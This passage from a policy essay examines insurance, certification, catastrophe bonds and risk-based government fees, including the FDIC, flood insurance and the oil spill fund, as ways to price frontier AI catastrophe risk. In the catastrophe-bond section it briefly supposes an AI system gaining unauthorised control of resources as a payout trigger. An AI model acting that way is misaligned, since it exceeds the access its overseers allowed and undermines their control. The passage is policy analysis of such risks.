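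Catastrophes are much harder to price in this way. Testers can find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen and how easily they can get past its safeguards, but no number of trial conversations will show how often somebody will use it to start a pandemic. Weil proposes that insurers base a frontier developer's premiums on the computing power used in training, tests of capability and safety, and how widely the developer deploys its models, and that they charge extra for whatever remains unclear.

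The surcharge for uncertainty could give developers a useful incentive to allow inspections. Suppose an insurer offers a developer $300 million of cover and believes the yearly chance of a full claim is between 1 and 5 percent. To be safe, it might price the policy at 5 percent, or $15 million before expenses. If the developer lets inspectors in and they conclude that the chance is about 2 percent, the price falls to $6 million. The developer saves $9 million by being open, even though it is no safer than before. The inspectors may also find problems, and the insurer can make renewal depend on fixing them.

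Trout and colleagues' proposals are mostly for businesses that build or use agents based on someone else's model. They advise insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, because one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once. The proposed market would therefore not cover losses for which a frontier developer is responsible. The report predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and virtually none above that.

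### Linking certification to cover

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, is trying to connect safety standards with insurance. Its co-founders are Rune Kvist, a former product lead at Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board. Trout is a research fellow there. All three have a financial interest in AI insurance, although Trout completed the research for his 2025 article before joining and without the company's funding. AIUC has raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely 2026).

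AIUC maintains AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it revises every quarter. To earn a certificate, a company must install specific safeguards and reach set scores in quarterly tests by outside evaluators. For example, it must limit invented answers by using filters that check whether the agent's statements have support, and by showing users the sources. The main international standard for managing AI, ISO 42001, doesn't mention invented answers. Organisations following it define and document their own checks, and it will probably change only about every five years.

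A certificate of this kind can make underwriting quicker, because the company arrives with recent test results. If the company later lets its safeguards lapse, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) describes how customers add to the pressure to adopt safeguards. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its AI tools against copyright claims, and within months rivals such as OpenAI and Adobe made similar promises. Smaller companies can't make such a promise credible on their own, so some have bought insurance. They need cover to win large contracts, and insurers won't provide it unless they install the required safeguards.

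This account of how a small software company might become more careful is persuasive, but customers have less reason to worry about catastrophes. A bank that buys an agent will want to know whether it leaks account details, but will care much less whether the underlying model could help a stranger build a weapon. Weil makes this point about UL, which manufacturers now pay to certify their products. He thinks UL stays honest because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might electrocute. But much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who had never bought anything from the developer.

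Weil therefore objects to recent bills that would have developers choose and pay the private organisations that certify them. He compares these certifiers to the credit-rating agencies that competed to approve risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer could hire the same experts, but it would lose money if they were too lenient. This suggests that certification, including AIUC's, is most trustworthy when whoever grants the certificate, or relies on it, has to pay a large share of the claims. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so its success among their customers would be weak evidence of how well insurers could supervise frontier developers.

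### What cyber insurers did not learn

The sceptics' main evidence comes from cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. In a 2025 paper, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use its history to argue that insurers are "unlikely to price coverage for AI safety risks" in ways that make companies safer. According to Trout's account of their findings, cyber premiums depend heavily on easily verified facts, such as a company's size and sector, and much less on how well it protects itself, so a careful company would pay about as much as a careless one of the same size and sector.

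To learn which precautions work and charge careful companies less, insurers would have needed to know, for many incidents, which precautions the victim had, how the attackers got in, and what the damage cost. They struggled to get the first two. They relied on annual questionnaires about precautions, which were often out of date by the time of an attack. The lawyers they hired to limit liability kept some of the investigators' findings from them, and even from the victims. For many years, insurers also didn't share what they did learn with one another, because they hoped it would help them set better prices than their rivals.

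Abraham and Schwarcz had made a broader case in 2022, with examples of insurers that charged too little in order to grow, failed to coordinate or encouraged box-ticking. Trout cites other research that supports them. One study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Another found that insurers covering lawsuits against company directors often do little to prevent misconduct. A third found that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits.

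AI insurers appear to be starting from a similar position. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters in a survey of the Lloyd's market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. But in a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may have chosen to insure better-run companies, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

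Trout replies that cyber insurers eventually improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and get information that cloud providers already hold. Most require multi-factor authentication, which shows that they can find a precaution that stays useful as attacks change. In 2021, several large insurers set up a company, CyberAcuView, to analyse their combined data.

Trout also argues that cyber insurers have priced the overall risk fairly well. In 2017 two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, but claims that year came to 32.4 percent of American cyber premiums. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and have since fallen back. He attributes the rise mostly to the pandemic and the sudden move to remote work.

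This shows that cyber insurance can be profitable, but it doesn't address the sceptics' concern, because an insurer can make money from customers who are hacked constantly as long as it charges enough and excludes the worst losses. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits contributed to the profits, and that the totals are weak evidence of whether insurers charged each customer the right price. Even for businesses that have it, cyber insurance covers only 28 percent of the losses from an average breach.

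The history of multi-factor authentication also supports both sides. Trout and colleagues say underwriters might have blunted the wave of ransomware attacks that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021 if they had been able to insist on this precaution much earlier. Competition for customers had made that difficult. Insurers identified an effective precaution, but only after their customers had suffered many of the attacks it could have prevented. Frontier developers can't count on having that much time to find precautions that work.

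Trout and colleagues think AI insurers could learn faster because much of their data is less sensitive. Publishing how often a system invents facts doesn't help an attacker the way publishing a security hole does. That is true of routine errors, but Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that developers may be as secretive about catastrophic risks as hacked companies are about breaches.

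Insurers may also behave differently when a single loss could ruin them. Trout reviewed their record with several kinds of disaster and concluded that they do fairly well when they know which risk they are covering. Life insurers plan for pandemics and came through COVID-19 in reasonable shape. Business interruption insurers had not planned for long lockdowns and lost heavily, partly because courts ruled that the pandemic was covered by policies that insurers thought excluded it. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks, the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

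The life insurers had records of earlier epidemics to learn from, so their success is weak evidence about a danger with no precedent. But the comparison suggests that a law on AI insurance should name the catastrophes it is meant to cover. Research on pollution also suggests this. Trout reports that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while insurance against severe accidents such as oil spills seems to have made them more careful.

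### Two ways to require insurance

Trout uses these lessons to compare two laws that would make AI insurance compulsory, one of which he expects to achieve very little.

| | Broad requirement | Narrow requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that deploy AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
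| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Permitted | None for the named catastrophes |
| Acceptable insurers | Any, including captives | Highly rated insurers, but no captives |

Under the broad requirement, Trout expects several insurers to compete for customers in a new market, make only a modest effort to study the risk, and wait for claims to learn whether their prices were right. That approach can work for small, frequent losses, but the first claim for a catastrophe could come too late for insurers to learn anything useful from it. Trout thinks they would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, and they might do little to address the risk even if they had to cover it. One industry insider told him that an insurer might at best set up a working group and at worst add the subject to the duties of someone already busy.

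The largest developers would probably insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. Captives are also spreading elsewhere in the industry, and Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, describes how they are changing the market for physical risks. Using captives for physical risks does no harm to outsiders, but a captive covering liability for catastrophes would share the developer's incentives.

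Under the narrow requirement, insurers couldn't exclude the risks they most want to avoid: the failure of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and damage that spreads through large numbers of AI agents. Because few companies would need cover and each policy would be large, an insurer could afford to study each developer closely.

Insurers willing to sell these policies are hard to find. Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few major companies might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Leaving aside expenses and investment income, an insurer charging those rates would break even if it had to pay the full limit once every 10 to 17 years. Trout expects that insurers would not offer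 much more than $500 million. These are informal estimates for a product that hardly exists, but they fit the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly obtained in 2025.

A $2 billion requirement would therefore be at least four times what existing insurers are likely to sell. If the government enforced it anyway, frontier development would have to stop, which Trout calls a "pyrrhic victory". He wants the requirement to lead to a new insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers. If the developers failed to set one up, the government could force insurance companies to provide cover through a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers share risks that none of them wants to take alone. He expects the pool to charge developers more than a mutual would and to invest less in preventing accidents, so the threat of one might persuade developers to set up the mutual.

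A $2 billion policy would pay only 2 percent of the damage from a $100 billion catastrophe. Its main purpose is to give an outside company enough at stake to insist on precautions.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe frontier developer from a dangerous one. Trout agrees that this would be very hard, but says a government agency "will also struggle", because nearly all the people who understand the technology work for the developers. If he is right, the objection applies equally to the indemnity fees he proposed in 2024. An insurer that can't base its premiums on how safe a developer is can still require particular safeguards as a condition of cover, but an agency could require the same safeguards through a licence. In his 2025 article, Trout still suggests that a well-designed government backstop could work like a Pigouvian tax, though the methods for setting its price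 need considerable work.

### A mutual owned by the developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose that frontier AI developers insure one another through a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared research. They argue that lawsuits are a poor way to learn from accidents, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft without an expert investigation into what went wrong.

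Mutuals have a better safety record than most insurers. Trout writes that they feature in nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective regulators. A mutual returns its surplus to its members rather than to outside shareholders, so members benefit directly when it prevents accidents. Members also understand the technology, and Trout suggests that developers could lend their engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective.

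Competitors have insured one another before. Mutual clubs of shipowners insure most of the world's merchant fleet against liability to others. Many of the largest American law firms also belong to mutuals, although they could buy commercial insurance (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The same article suggests that AI developers might form mutuals too if the law made them share responsibility for one another's catastrophes.

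The closest model is nuclear power. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed American operators how much uninsured damage they could suffer themselves. They set up an institute to train staff, inspect one another's plants and share information about incidents. They backed it with a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which rewarded good performance with lower premiums. Serious incidents became much rarer in the following decades, but the government also regulated reactors throughout, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the mutual.

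The nuclear operators were insuring against damage to their own businesses, such as the loss of a valuable plant after its owner skimped on maintenance. An AI mutual would mostly cover harm to other people, and a developer whose model helped someone attack a power grid might keep its computers, staff and model. Developers share an interest in avoiding a disaster that turns the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power, but each would prefer its rivals to pay for preventing one.

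The mutual's finances would also be fragile at first. Suppose five developers each bought $2 billion of cover for an annual premium of 10 percent of the limit. The mutual would collect $1 billion a year, so it would need two years without claims to save enough for one full payout. Until then it would need capital from its members, reinsurance, or the right to bill members after a loss. With so few members, it could hardly spread the risk the way a car insurer does.

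Sharing losses would not automatically make the members careful either. If the five split a $2 billion claim equally, the company that caused it would pay only $400 million. The other four would pay $1.6 billion between them, so they would want to inspect that company. They could do this well only if it let them see its security and unreleased models, which it would want to hide from competitors. A permanent staff of inspectors who were forbidden to pass on what they saw would help.

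The greater danger is that the members would agree to set lax standards and low premiums. This would save them all money in the short run, while the public would bear any damage above the policy limits. Trout stresses that no single member would control the board, but in a group of five, three could outvote the others. Each member would also have a reason to inspect the others leniently, because the company it inspected this year might inspect it the next.

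Trout points out that an insurer covering a whole industry, such as all frontier developers, could reduce its claims by keeping standards low. Courts tend to judge negligence by comparing a company with normal practice among its peers, and the insurer would help determine what is normal. It would press the worst company to catch up but would have little reason to help the best one improve. Strict liability largely removes this incentive, because following normal practice would no longer be a defence.

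The law could provide other checks. Trout would accept only insurers with a high rating for financial strength, which should make it harder for members to push premiums too low. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Insurers in the United States are exempt from much federal antitrust law, but not if they organise a boycott, so the mutual would need good evidence before it refused to cover a dangerous developer. The developer would probably challenge the decision in court.

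### Catastrophe bonds as a source of prices

Investors could also take on some of the risk. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a company set up for the bond, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurs, some or all of the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

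One advantage of this arrangement over an ordinary insurance policy is that the money is available from the start, so a catastrophe can't bankrupt the party that promised to pay.

Investors in catastrophe bonds usually demand several times the amount they expect to lose. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year, plus four to six times that amount as a reward for taking the risk, for a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. They suggest that regulation and growing investor confidence could help the market reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. A market of that size would cover at most 5 percent of a $100 billion disaster.

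The prices could be more valuable than the insurance cover. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on an independent index of its safety practices. Investors who disagreed with the index could demand more or less than it implied. Unlike experts answering a survey, they would lose money if they underestimated the risk and a catastrophe followed.

But a coupon alone doesn't reveal the probability of a catastrophe. A 12 percent coupon could reflect an expected loss of 2 percent plus a 10 percent reward for uncertainty, which is five times the expected loss. It could also reflect an expected loss of 4 percent plus an 8 percent reward, which is only twice the expected loss and at the low end for existing catastrophe bonds. An official who used the coupon to set a government fee would have to guess how much of it was a reward for uncertainty.

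Differences between developers' bond rates would be easier to interpret. Suppose one developer pays 12 percent and another pays 9 percent on bonds with identical terms. If investors want the same multiple of the expected loss from both, they think the second developer is three-quarters as risky as the first, whatever the multiple is. An agency could use that ratio to adjust each developer's fee, even if it had to estimate the industry's total risk another way.

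Whether a catastrophe bond's price reflects a developer's risk depends on what triggers a payout. If investors lose their money only when a court finds a particular developer liable, the coupon reflects that developer's risk, but the case could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of resources, would allow faster payment, though it might happen without causing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe might happen without triggering payment. Payment could instead depend on total AI losses across the industry passing a set level. Nobody would have to prove whose system was responsible, but every developer's bond would then carry the same risk, so bond prices would not show which developers were safer.

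AI bonds would also be less attractive to investors than hurricane bonds. A hurricane rarely has much effect on the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI companies' shares to crash just as the bondholders lost their money. Investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares or demand a higher coupon, which would make the catastrophe look more likely than they believed it was.

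Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might equally have declined because they disliked the trigger, distrusted the safety index or worried that they would be unable to resell the bonds.

The prices would also contain little information about the worst outcomes. A bondholder who loses the entire investment loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion. An investor has no financial reason to demand a higher coupon for the chance of human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect the coupon or the principal.

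## How governments have priced risk in other programmes

Trout's proposed programme would need a government agency to charge each developer according to its risk, which his 2025 article admits governments struggle to do. The US government began charging banks by risk in 1993, though most paid nothing for a decade afterwards. In 2021 it began basing flood premiums on the risk to each property. It financed its oil spill fund with a flat tax per barrel, and its charges for nuclear accidents and terrorism are also essentially flat.

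### Deposit insurance

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays its depositors, up to a limit, from a fund that banks pay into. For nearly 60 years after the scheme began in 1934, every bank paid the same rate, initially about 8.3 cents a year per $100 of deposits. A bank that made riskier loans could keep the extra profit in good years while paying no more for its insurance than a cautious rival.

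After many banks failed in the 1980s, Congress ordered the FDIC in 1991 to charge banks premiums based on risk. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that followed. The FDIC sorted banks into nine classes based on their capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses before the FDIC has to, and the confidential rating that government examiners give each bank. The FDIC thought examiners' judgements were more informative than published accounts, but it included capital so that a weak bank could see how to earn a lower premium.

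The classes separated risky banks from safe ones very well. When the FDIC applied them to data from 1985 to 2000, it found that 0.77 percent of banks in the healthiest class failed within five years, compared with 28.84 percent in the weakest. A bank in the weakest class was about 37 times as likely to fail as one in the healthiest, but in 1993 its premium was only 35 percent higher.

The FDIC deliberately kept the gap between premiums for healthy and weak banks small. It had to rebuild its fund, and because most banks were in the healthiest class, it couldn't raise enough money without charging them a lot. It also worried that a premium reflecting the full risk might make a weak bank fail, which is the event it insures against.

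If each failure cost the fund 10 percent of the bank's deposits, the expected loss per $100 of deposits would be about 56 cents a year higher in the weakest class than in the healthiest. Comparing this gap with the difference in premiums would show how much of the risk the premiums reflected.

| Years | Premium per $100, healthiest class | Premium per $100, weakest class | Share of the difference in risk reflected |
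|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | 23 cents | 31 cents | 14% |
| 1996–2006 | Nothing | 27 cents | 48% |
| 2007–2008 | 5 to 7 cents | 43 cents | 64–68% |

Banks in danger of dropping to the weakest class had more to lose in 1996 to 2006 than before, which makes the figures look like an improvement, but hardly any banks were in that position. The fund had reached its legal target of 1.25 percent of insured deposits in 1995, and the FDIC soon cut the charge for 92 percent of banks to the legal minimum of $2,000 a year, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *A brief history of reserves and premiums*. In 1996 Congress abolished the minimum and barred the FDIC from charging the healthiest class while the fund stayed at its target.

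About 95 percent of banks paid no deposit insurance premiums for the next ten years, so within that group a recklessly growing bank paid the same as a cautious one. In 2005 the FDIC's chairman told Congress that more than 1,100 new banks held $262 billion of deposits and had never paid a premium.

Congress treated deposit insurance premiums mainly as a way to fill the insurance fund, so it saw little need for them once the fund was full. In 2000 the FDIC complained that most banks paid nothing when they were doing well and high premiums when the industry was weak and banks were failing. In *Deposit Insurance Pricing*, Shaffer called both the earlier high premiums and the near-zero premiums that followed overreactions.

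An AI programme could easily repeat this mistake. If developers paid $2 billion a year and no catastrophe happened for ten years, the fund would hold $20 billion plus interest, and developers would ask why they were still paying. But the fee is supposed to give them a reason to be careful, however much the fund holds, so it shouldn't fall unless the risk has fallen.

In 2006, Congress let the FDIC resume charging every bank. The FDIC then merged its nine risk classes into four and began to charge different rates within the healthiest one. It revised its formula for large banks in 2011 and for small banks in 2016, after hundreds of failures showed which features of a bank predicted trouble. Banks now keep paying even when the fund is above its legal minimum of 1.35 percent of insured deposits. The FDIC's target for 2026 is 2 percent (regreport.info, *2% designated reserve ratio continued for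 FDIC insurance fund*, 2025). The fund held $150.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) and had reached 1.48 percent of insured deposits by the second quarter of 2026 (FDIC release, republished by Compliance Alliance).

It is harder to say whether risk-based premiums have made banks safer. The Cato Institute has argued that flat premiums encouraged banks to take more risk, as theory predicts. The FDIC's failure rates don't test this, because many of them come from years before any bank paid by risk. They show that the classes identified weak banks, but not whether the premiums changed what banks did. A simple comparison of banks before and after 1993 wouldn't isolate the effect of the premiums either, because the 1991 law also reformed how regulators supervise and close banks, as the FDIC notes in its history.

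The system works in large part because the FDIC is a supervisor as well as an insurer. It can examine banks, and the 1991 law requires regulators to restrict a bank more severely as its capital falls. Regulators can also close a bank before its losses grow. These powers help restrain the weakest banks even when the FDIC undercharges them. An AI agency that could only charge fees would not have this protection if it set them too low.

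The FDIC can also find out whether its formula works. Few banks failed in the years before 2006, so it based small banks' premiums partly on the estimated chance that examiners would downgrade a healthy bank within a year. Hundreds of banks failed soon afterwards, so it could then correct the formula. An AI agency could similarly base its fees on the chance that inspectors would find a serious fault at a developer. That would be better than charging by computing power alone, but the agency might never learn how well those faults predicted catastrophes.

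Examiners' ratings are also an encouraging precedent for an AI agency that had to keep developers' evidence confidential. The FDIC bases each bank's premium on evidence that the public never sees, and it restricts disclosure of the bank's risk class for that reason.

### Flood insurance

The US government began selling flood insurance in 1968, because private insurers knew too little about flood risk to offer cover that many people could afford. The National Flood Insurance Program now has about 4.5 million policies and provides more than $1.3 trillion of cover. It collects about $4.6 billion a year from policyholders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026).

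Homeowners often buy federal flood insurance from a private insurer, which handles the paperwork and the claims. But the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets the premiums, and the government bears the losses. The insurer therefore loses nothing if a house floods, and has little financial reason to care whether the premium was high enough. If a government hired insurers to run an AI programme on the same terms, it would gain their staff and experience, but they would again have little financial reason to make sure the premiums covered the risk.

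Congress wanted the National Flood Insurance Program to be both affordable and solvent, and for decades it put affordability first. It required FEMA to offer many owners discounts, and FEMA barely changed its pricing method for half a century. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* explains that when a new map showed a higher flood risk for a property than the old one, FEMA could let the owner keep the old rate and charge other policyholders more to make up the difference.

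The National Flood Insurance Program's debt to the Treasury never exceeded $1 billion between 1980 and 2004, and several times it fell to zero. After the 2005 hurricane season, which included Katrina, the debt grew to almost $16.9 billion by the end of the 2006 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). The earlier twenty-five years of manageable debts were poor evidence of whether premiums were adequate, because most of the expected loss came from disasters that hadn't happened yet. An AI programme could charge far too little and still look sound for just as long.

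The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, testified in 2026 that FEMA had borrowed about $38.5 billion since 2005 for its flood insurance programme. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt in 2017 so that the programme could pay claims from three hurricanes. The programme still owes $22.5 billion, nearly five times what it collects in a year, and pays about $619 million a year in interest.

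Policyholders are supposed to repay this debt. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2023) estimates that repaying it over 30 years would take about $1.9 billion a year, equivalent to a 60 percent surcharge on every policy in the first year. Such a surcharge would make some policyholders pay for floods that happened before they owned a house, and could lead people to drop their cover. GAO doubts that FEMA will ever repay the debt as it stands.

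In October 2021 FEMA introduced Risk Rating 2.0, which sets premiums according to each property's flood risk. By December 2022 the median premium was $689 a year, but it needed to be $1,288 to cover the full risk. About a third of policyholders were already paying enough to cover their full risk, and many of those had received a reduction. For 9 percent of policyholders, premiums needed to rise by more than 300 percent.

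Most of these increases will come slowly, because the law limits them to 18 percent a year for main homes. A premium that has to quadruple will take about nine years, even if the risk and building costs stay the same. GAO expects it to take until 2037 for 95 percent of policies to reach their full price, and estimates that the shortfall until then will total $27 billion.

The new prices have also met political resistance. *Trump administration fights Republican effort to lower flood insurance costs* (Frank, 2026) reports that FEMA had planned to introduce them in October 2020, a month before the presidential election, but President Trump delayed them by a year. In 2023 ten Republican-led states sued to stop them. Louisiana, which leads the case, has 400,000 of the programme's policies. Many are in poorer areas near the coast, where premiums have risen by hundreds or thousands of dollars.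 State officials say some residents are moving away because they can't afford to stay.

That is a real hardship, but it is also roughly what a risk-based charge does. It discourages people from living where floods are likely.

The new prices are still in place. In July 2026 Trump's Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, repeating many of the arguments the Biden administration made. A council Trump set up to review FEMA also recommended keeping the prices. Chad Berginnis, who heads an association of floodplain managers that supports them, told Frank that this fitted the president's complaints about what disasters cost the federal government.

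Researchers have found that insured homeowners are less careless than one might expect with such cheap cover. Trout, citing studies of Germany and the United States, writes that the programme's pricing would probably create moral hazard "if it weren't for quirks of human psychology". One likely reason is that anxious people are more inclined to buy insurance and may also be more inclined to protect their homes. It would be rash to expect the same from AI developers, given the large body of research Trout cites in which managers resist spending on safety when it reduces profits.

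Residents can buy cover from the programme only if their community takes part, and participating communities must enforce rules on land use and new buildings in the most dangerous areas. These rules give the government some influence over precautions even where the premium is wrong.

Low premiums haven't led most people to buy insurance. GAO's *Flood Insurance* report of October 2026 found that 86 percent of high-risk properties had no federal cover. The number of federal policies fell from 5.5 million in 2010 to 4.5 million in 2026, though growth in private policies offset the decline.

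That private growth could make the government's pricing problem worse. The Congressional Research Service warns that private insurers may pick the properties they can cover for less than FEMA charges, and leave it the most flood-prone ones. FEMA can't turn down a property for being too risky. An AI programme would have the same problem if it charged every developer the same rate and let those with private cover leave. The safest developers would probably find cover first, leaving the government to insure the most dangerous ones for a fee based on the average risk before the others left.

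### Oil spills

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress responded with a law that made spillers liable for clean-up and damage. The law also financed a fund to pay quickly for spill response and for some victims' losses. The fund's main income was a tax on domestic crude oil and imported petroleum products, which began in 1990 at 5 cents a barrel and reached 9 cents in 2017.

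The tax did not depend on how safely a company handled its oil. A company that brought in 10 million barrels a year at the later rate paid $900,000, whether its tankers were new and well crewed or old and badly maintained. Spending another $5 million a year on preventing spills would not have lowered its tax.

The oil spill tax has also depended more on Congress's timetable than on the danger of spills. It lapsed from the end of 1994 until 2006, again for 2019, and, as the IRS confirmed, on 31 December 2025. The Tax Adviser still listed it as expired in mid-2026. The fund doesn't urgently need the money. It held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 financial year and earned more in interest than it had recently been spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). As with the banks, the fund's size has become an argument for charging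 nothing.

Trout writes that national compensation funds of this kind create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance. He bases this on "theory and common sense" and doesn't cite a study that measured how oil companies behaved. The theory is sound for a fund that takes over a company's liability and charges every company the same, because a company then saves no money by being careful.

Spillers remain liable under the American oil fund, and the government can recover the fund's costs from them. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, BP and the other responsible companies paid about $67 billion themselves. The fund can now spend at most $1.5 billion on a single spill, about 2 percent of that. Liability therefore still gives an oil company rich enough to pay for its spills a strong reason to prevent them.

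The fund weakens that reason in some cases. Under certain conditions, the law limits what a spiller owes, and a company that has spent more than its limit can ask the fund to repay the difference. When a company is too poor to pay for its spills, the fund changes little and mainly helps the victims. "Worst" therefore seems too harsh for this fund.

The criticism would apply much more strongly to an AI programme that indemnified developers, as Trout proposed, and based its fees only on the size of their training runs. A developer would then have less financial reason to be careful than an oil company has today.

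Some public programmes do charge according to risk. A bank pays the FDIC more for deposit insurance if examiners find serious problems, and under Risk Rating 2.0, the federal flood insurance pricing system, a homeowner in a safer place pays less. A private insurer that charges flat premiums can ignore differences in risk just as a flat tax does.

### Why governments undercharge

Congress has often written the price, or a limit on it, into law. It required the FDIC to charge banks a flat rate until the 1991 reform, then stopped it from charging most of them. It also limits the yearly rise in flood premiums, and it set the oil tax in cents per barrel. Such rules are slow to change even when officials know that they are wrong. The FDIC recommended in 2001 that Congress let it charge every bank again, but Congress did not do so until 2006. An AI developer might release several generations of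 models during a delay that long.

The 2006 law offers a better model. It left the risk classes and most of the formula to the FDIC. The FDIC's board could raise or lower all rates by up to 3 cents per $100 without a new public consultation. Congress could order an AI agency to charge by expected harm and leave the calculation to its staff. This wouldn't guarantee accurate fees, since the FDIC chose to undercharge weak banks even when the law allowed it to charge more.

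Under any risk-based charge, the people or companies that owe the most may be the least able to pay. GAO's solution for flood insurance is to charge everyone the full premium and give separate help, paid for in the federal budget, to those who need it. This shows taxpayers what they are paying and preserves the incentive to reduce risk.

Suppose an AI start-up owes a fee of $50 million and Congress wants it to pay only $10 million. Congress could give it an 80 percent discount, or charge the full fee and give it a fixed grant of $40 million. The start-up initially pays $10 million either way, but halving its risk would save it $5 million with the discount and $25 million with the grant. The grant therefore gives it five times as much financial incentive to become safer.

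Lobbying also pushes charges down. In 1950, after the banking industry complained about the size of its premiums and the fund, the FDIC began paying rebates, which continued until failures mounted in the 1980s. Higher charges fall on people who know they will pay them, while the cost of undercharging is spread across taxpayers who may never notice it. Frontier developers would have even more reason to lobby than banks or homeowners, because there are few of them and each could save billions of dollars.

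Careful payers may push for prices that reflect risk if they have to cover the losses of careless ones. Banks replenish the FDIC's fund after failures, so a safe bank gains when a risky one pays more. The FDIC used this argument when it told Congress that older banks were subsidising new ones. Most of the public comments it received in the early 1990s supported a separate class for the very safest banks, although the FDIC decided against one. This pressure is weaker in flood insurance, because Congress can cancel the programme's debt and leave taxpayers with the loss. If taxpayers covered every shortfall in an AI programme, careful developers would have little reason to object when a careless one paid too little.

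The hardest problem is probably timing, because an official who raises a charge upsets people at once, while the loss from keeping it low may come decades later, under a successor. FEMA's flood insurance premiums were too low for many years before Hurricane Katrina exposed the shortfall. A private insurer can also underprice to win customers, but it eventually runs out of capital, whereas FEMA could borrow from the Treasury.

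Trout hopes that a sunset clause would force Congress to reconsider an AI programme regularly. Repeated expiry dates have achieved little in the flood programme. Congress passed 35 short extensions between late 2017 and August 2026 without a comprehensive reform. The latest lasts until 11 December 2026, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026). When millions of people depend on a programme, letting it lapse is so disruptive that renewing it unchanged is the easiest choice.

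Large losses have been more effective at changing how governments price risk. The bank failures of the 1980s led to the 1991 law, and FEMA's new flood prices followed more than a decade of heavy borrowing. But the United States could absorb those losses and learn from them, and it may not be able to do the same after the first AI catastrophe.

Congress could face some of the same pressure earlier if the accounts showed when premiums were too low. GAO points out that the shortfall in flood premiums doesn't appear in the federal budget and becomes visible only when FEMA has to borrow after a disaster. It wants FEMA to report each year on whether premiums cover the risk. An AI agency could go further and record the shortfall as spending. If it estimated a developer's expected harm at $2 billion a year and charged $500 million, the budget would show a $1.5 billion subsidy to that developer every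 year, even when nothing went wrong.

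## Public and private insurers compared on the same risk

Governments have often undercharged for risk, but private insurers might have done no better with the same customers. To find out, researchers need a public and a private insurer that cover the same risk, and customers who can't choose between them. In 1995 Wheelock and Wilson found that banks in the Kansas state deposit insurance system were more likely to fail than banks outside it. But the insurance may have attracted banks that were already reckless, so their result doesn't show that it made banks reckless.

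The best test so far, which looked at insurance for underground fuel tanks at American petrol stations, favours private insurance, but a comparison of building insurers in Switzerland favours public monopolies.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground steel tanks rust and leak petrol into soil and drinking water. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for clean-ups and compensate anyone harmed. Owners could buy private insurance of at least $1 million per leak or join a state fund that offered similar cover. Many petrol stations were small businesses that a serious leak would have bankrupted, so the EPA faced a small version of the judgment-proof problem.

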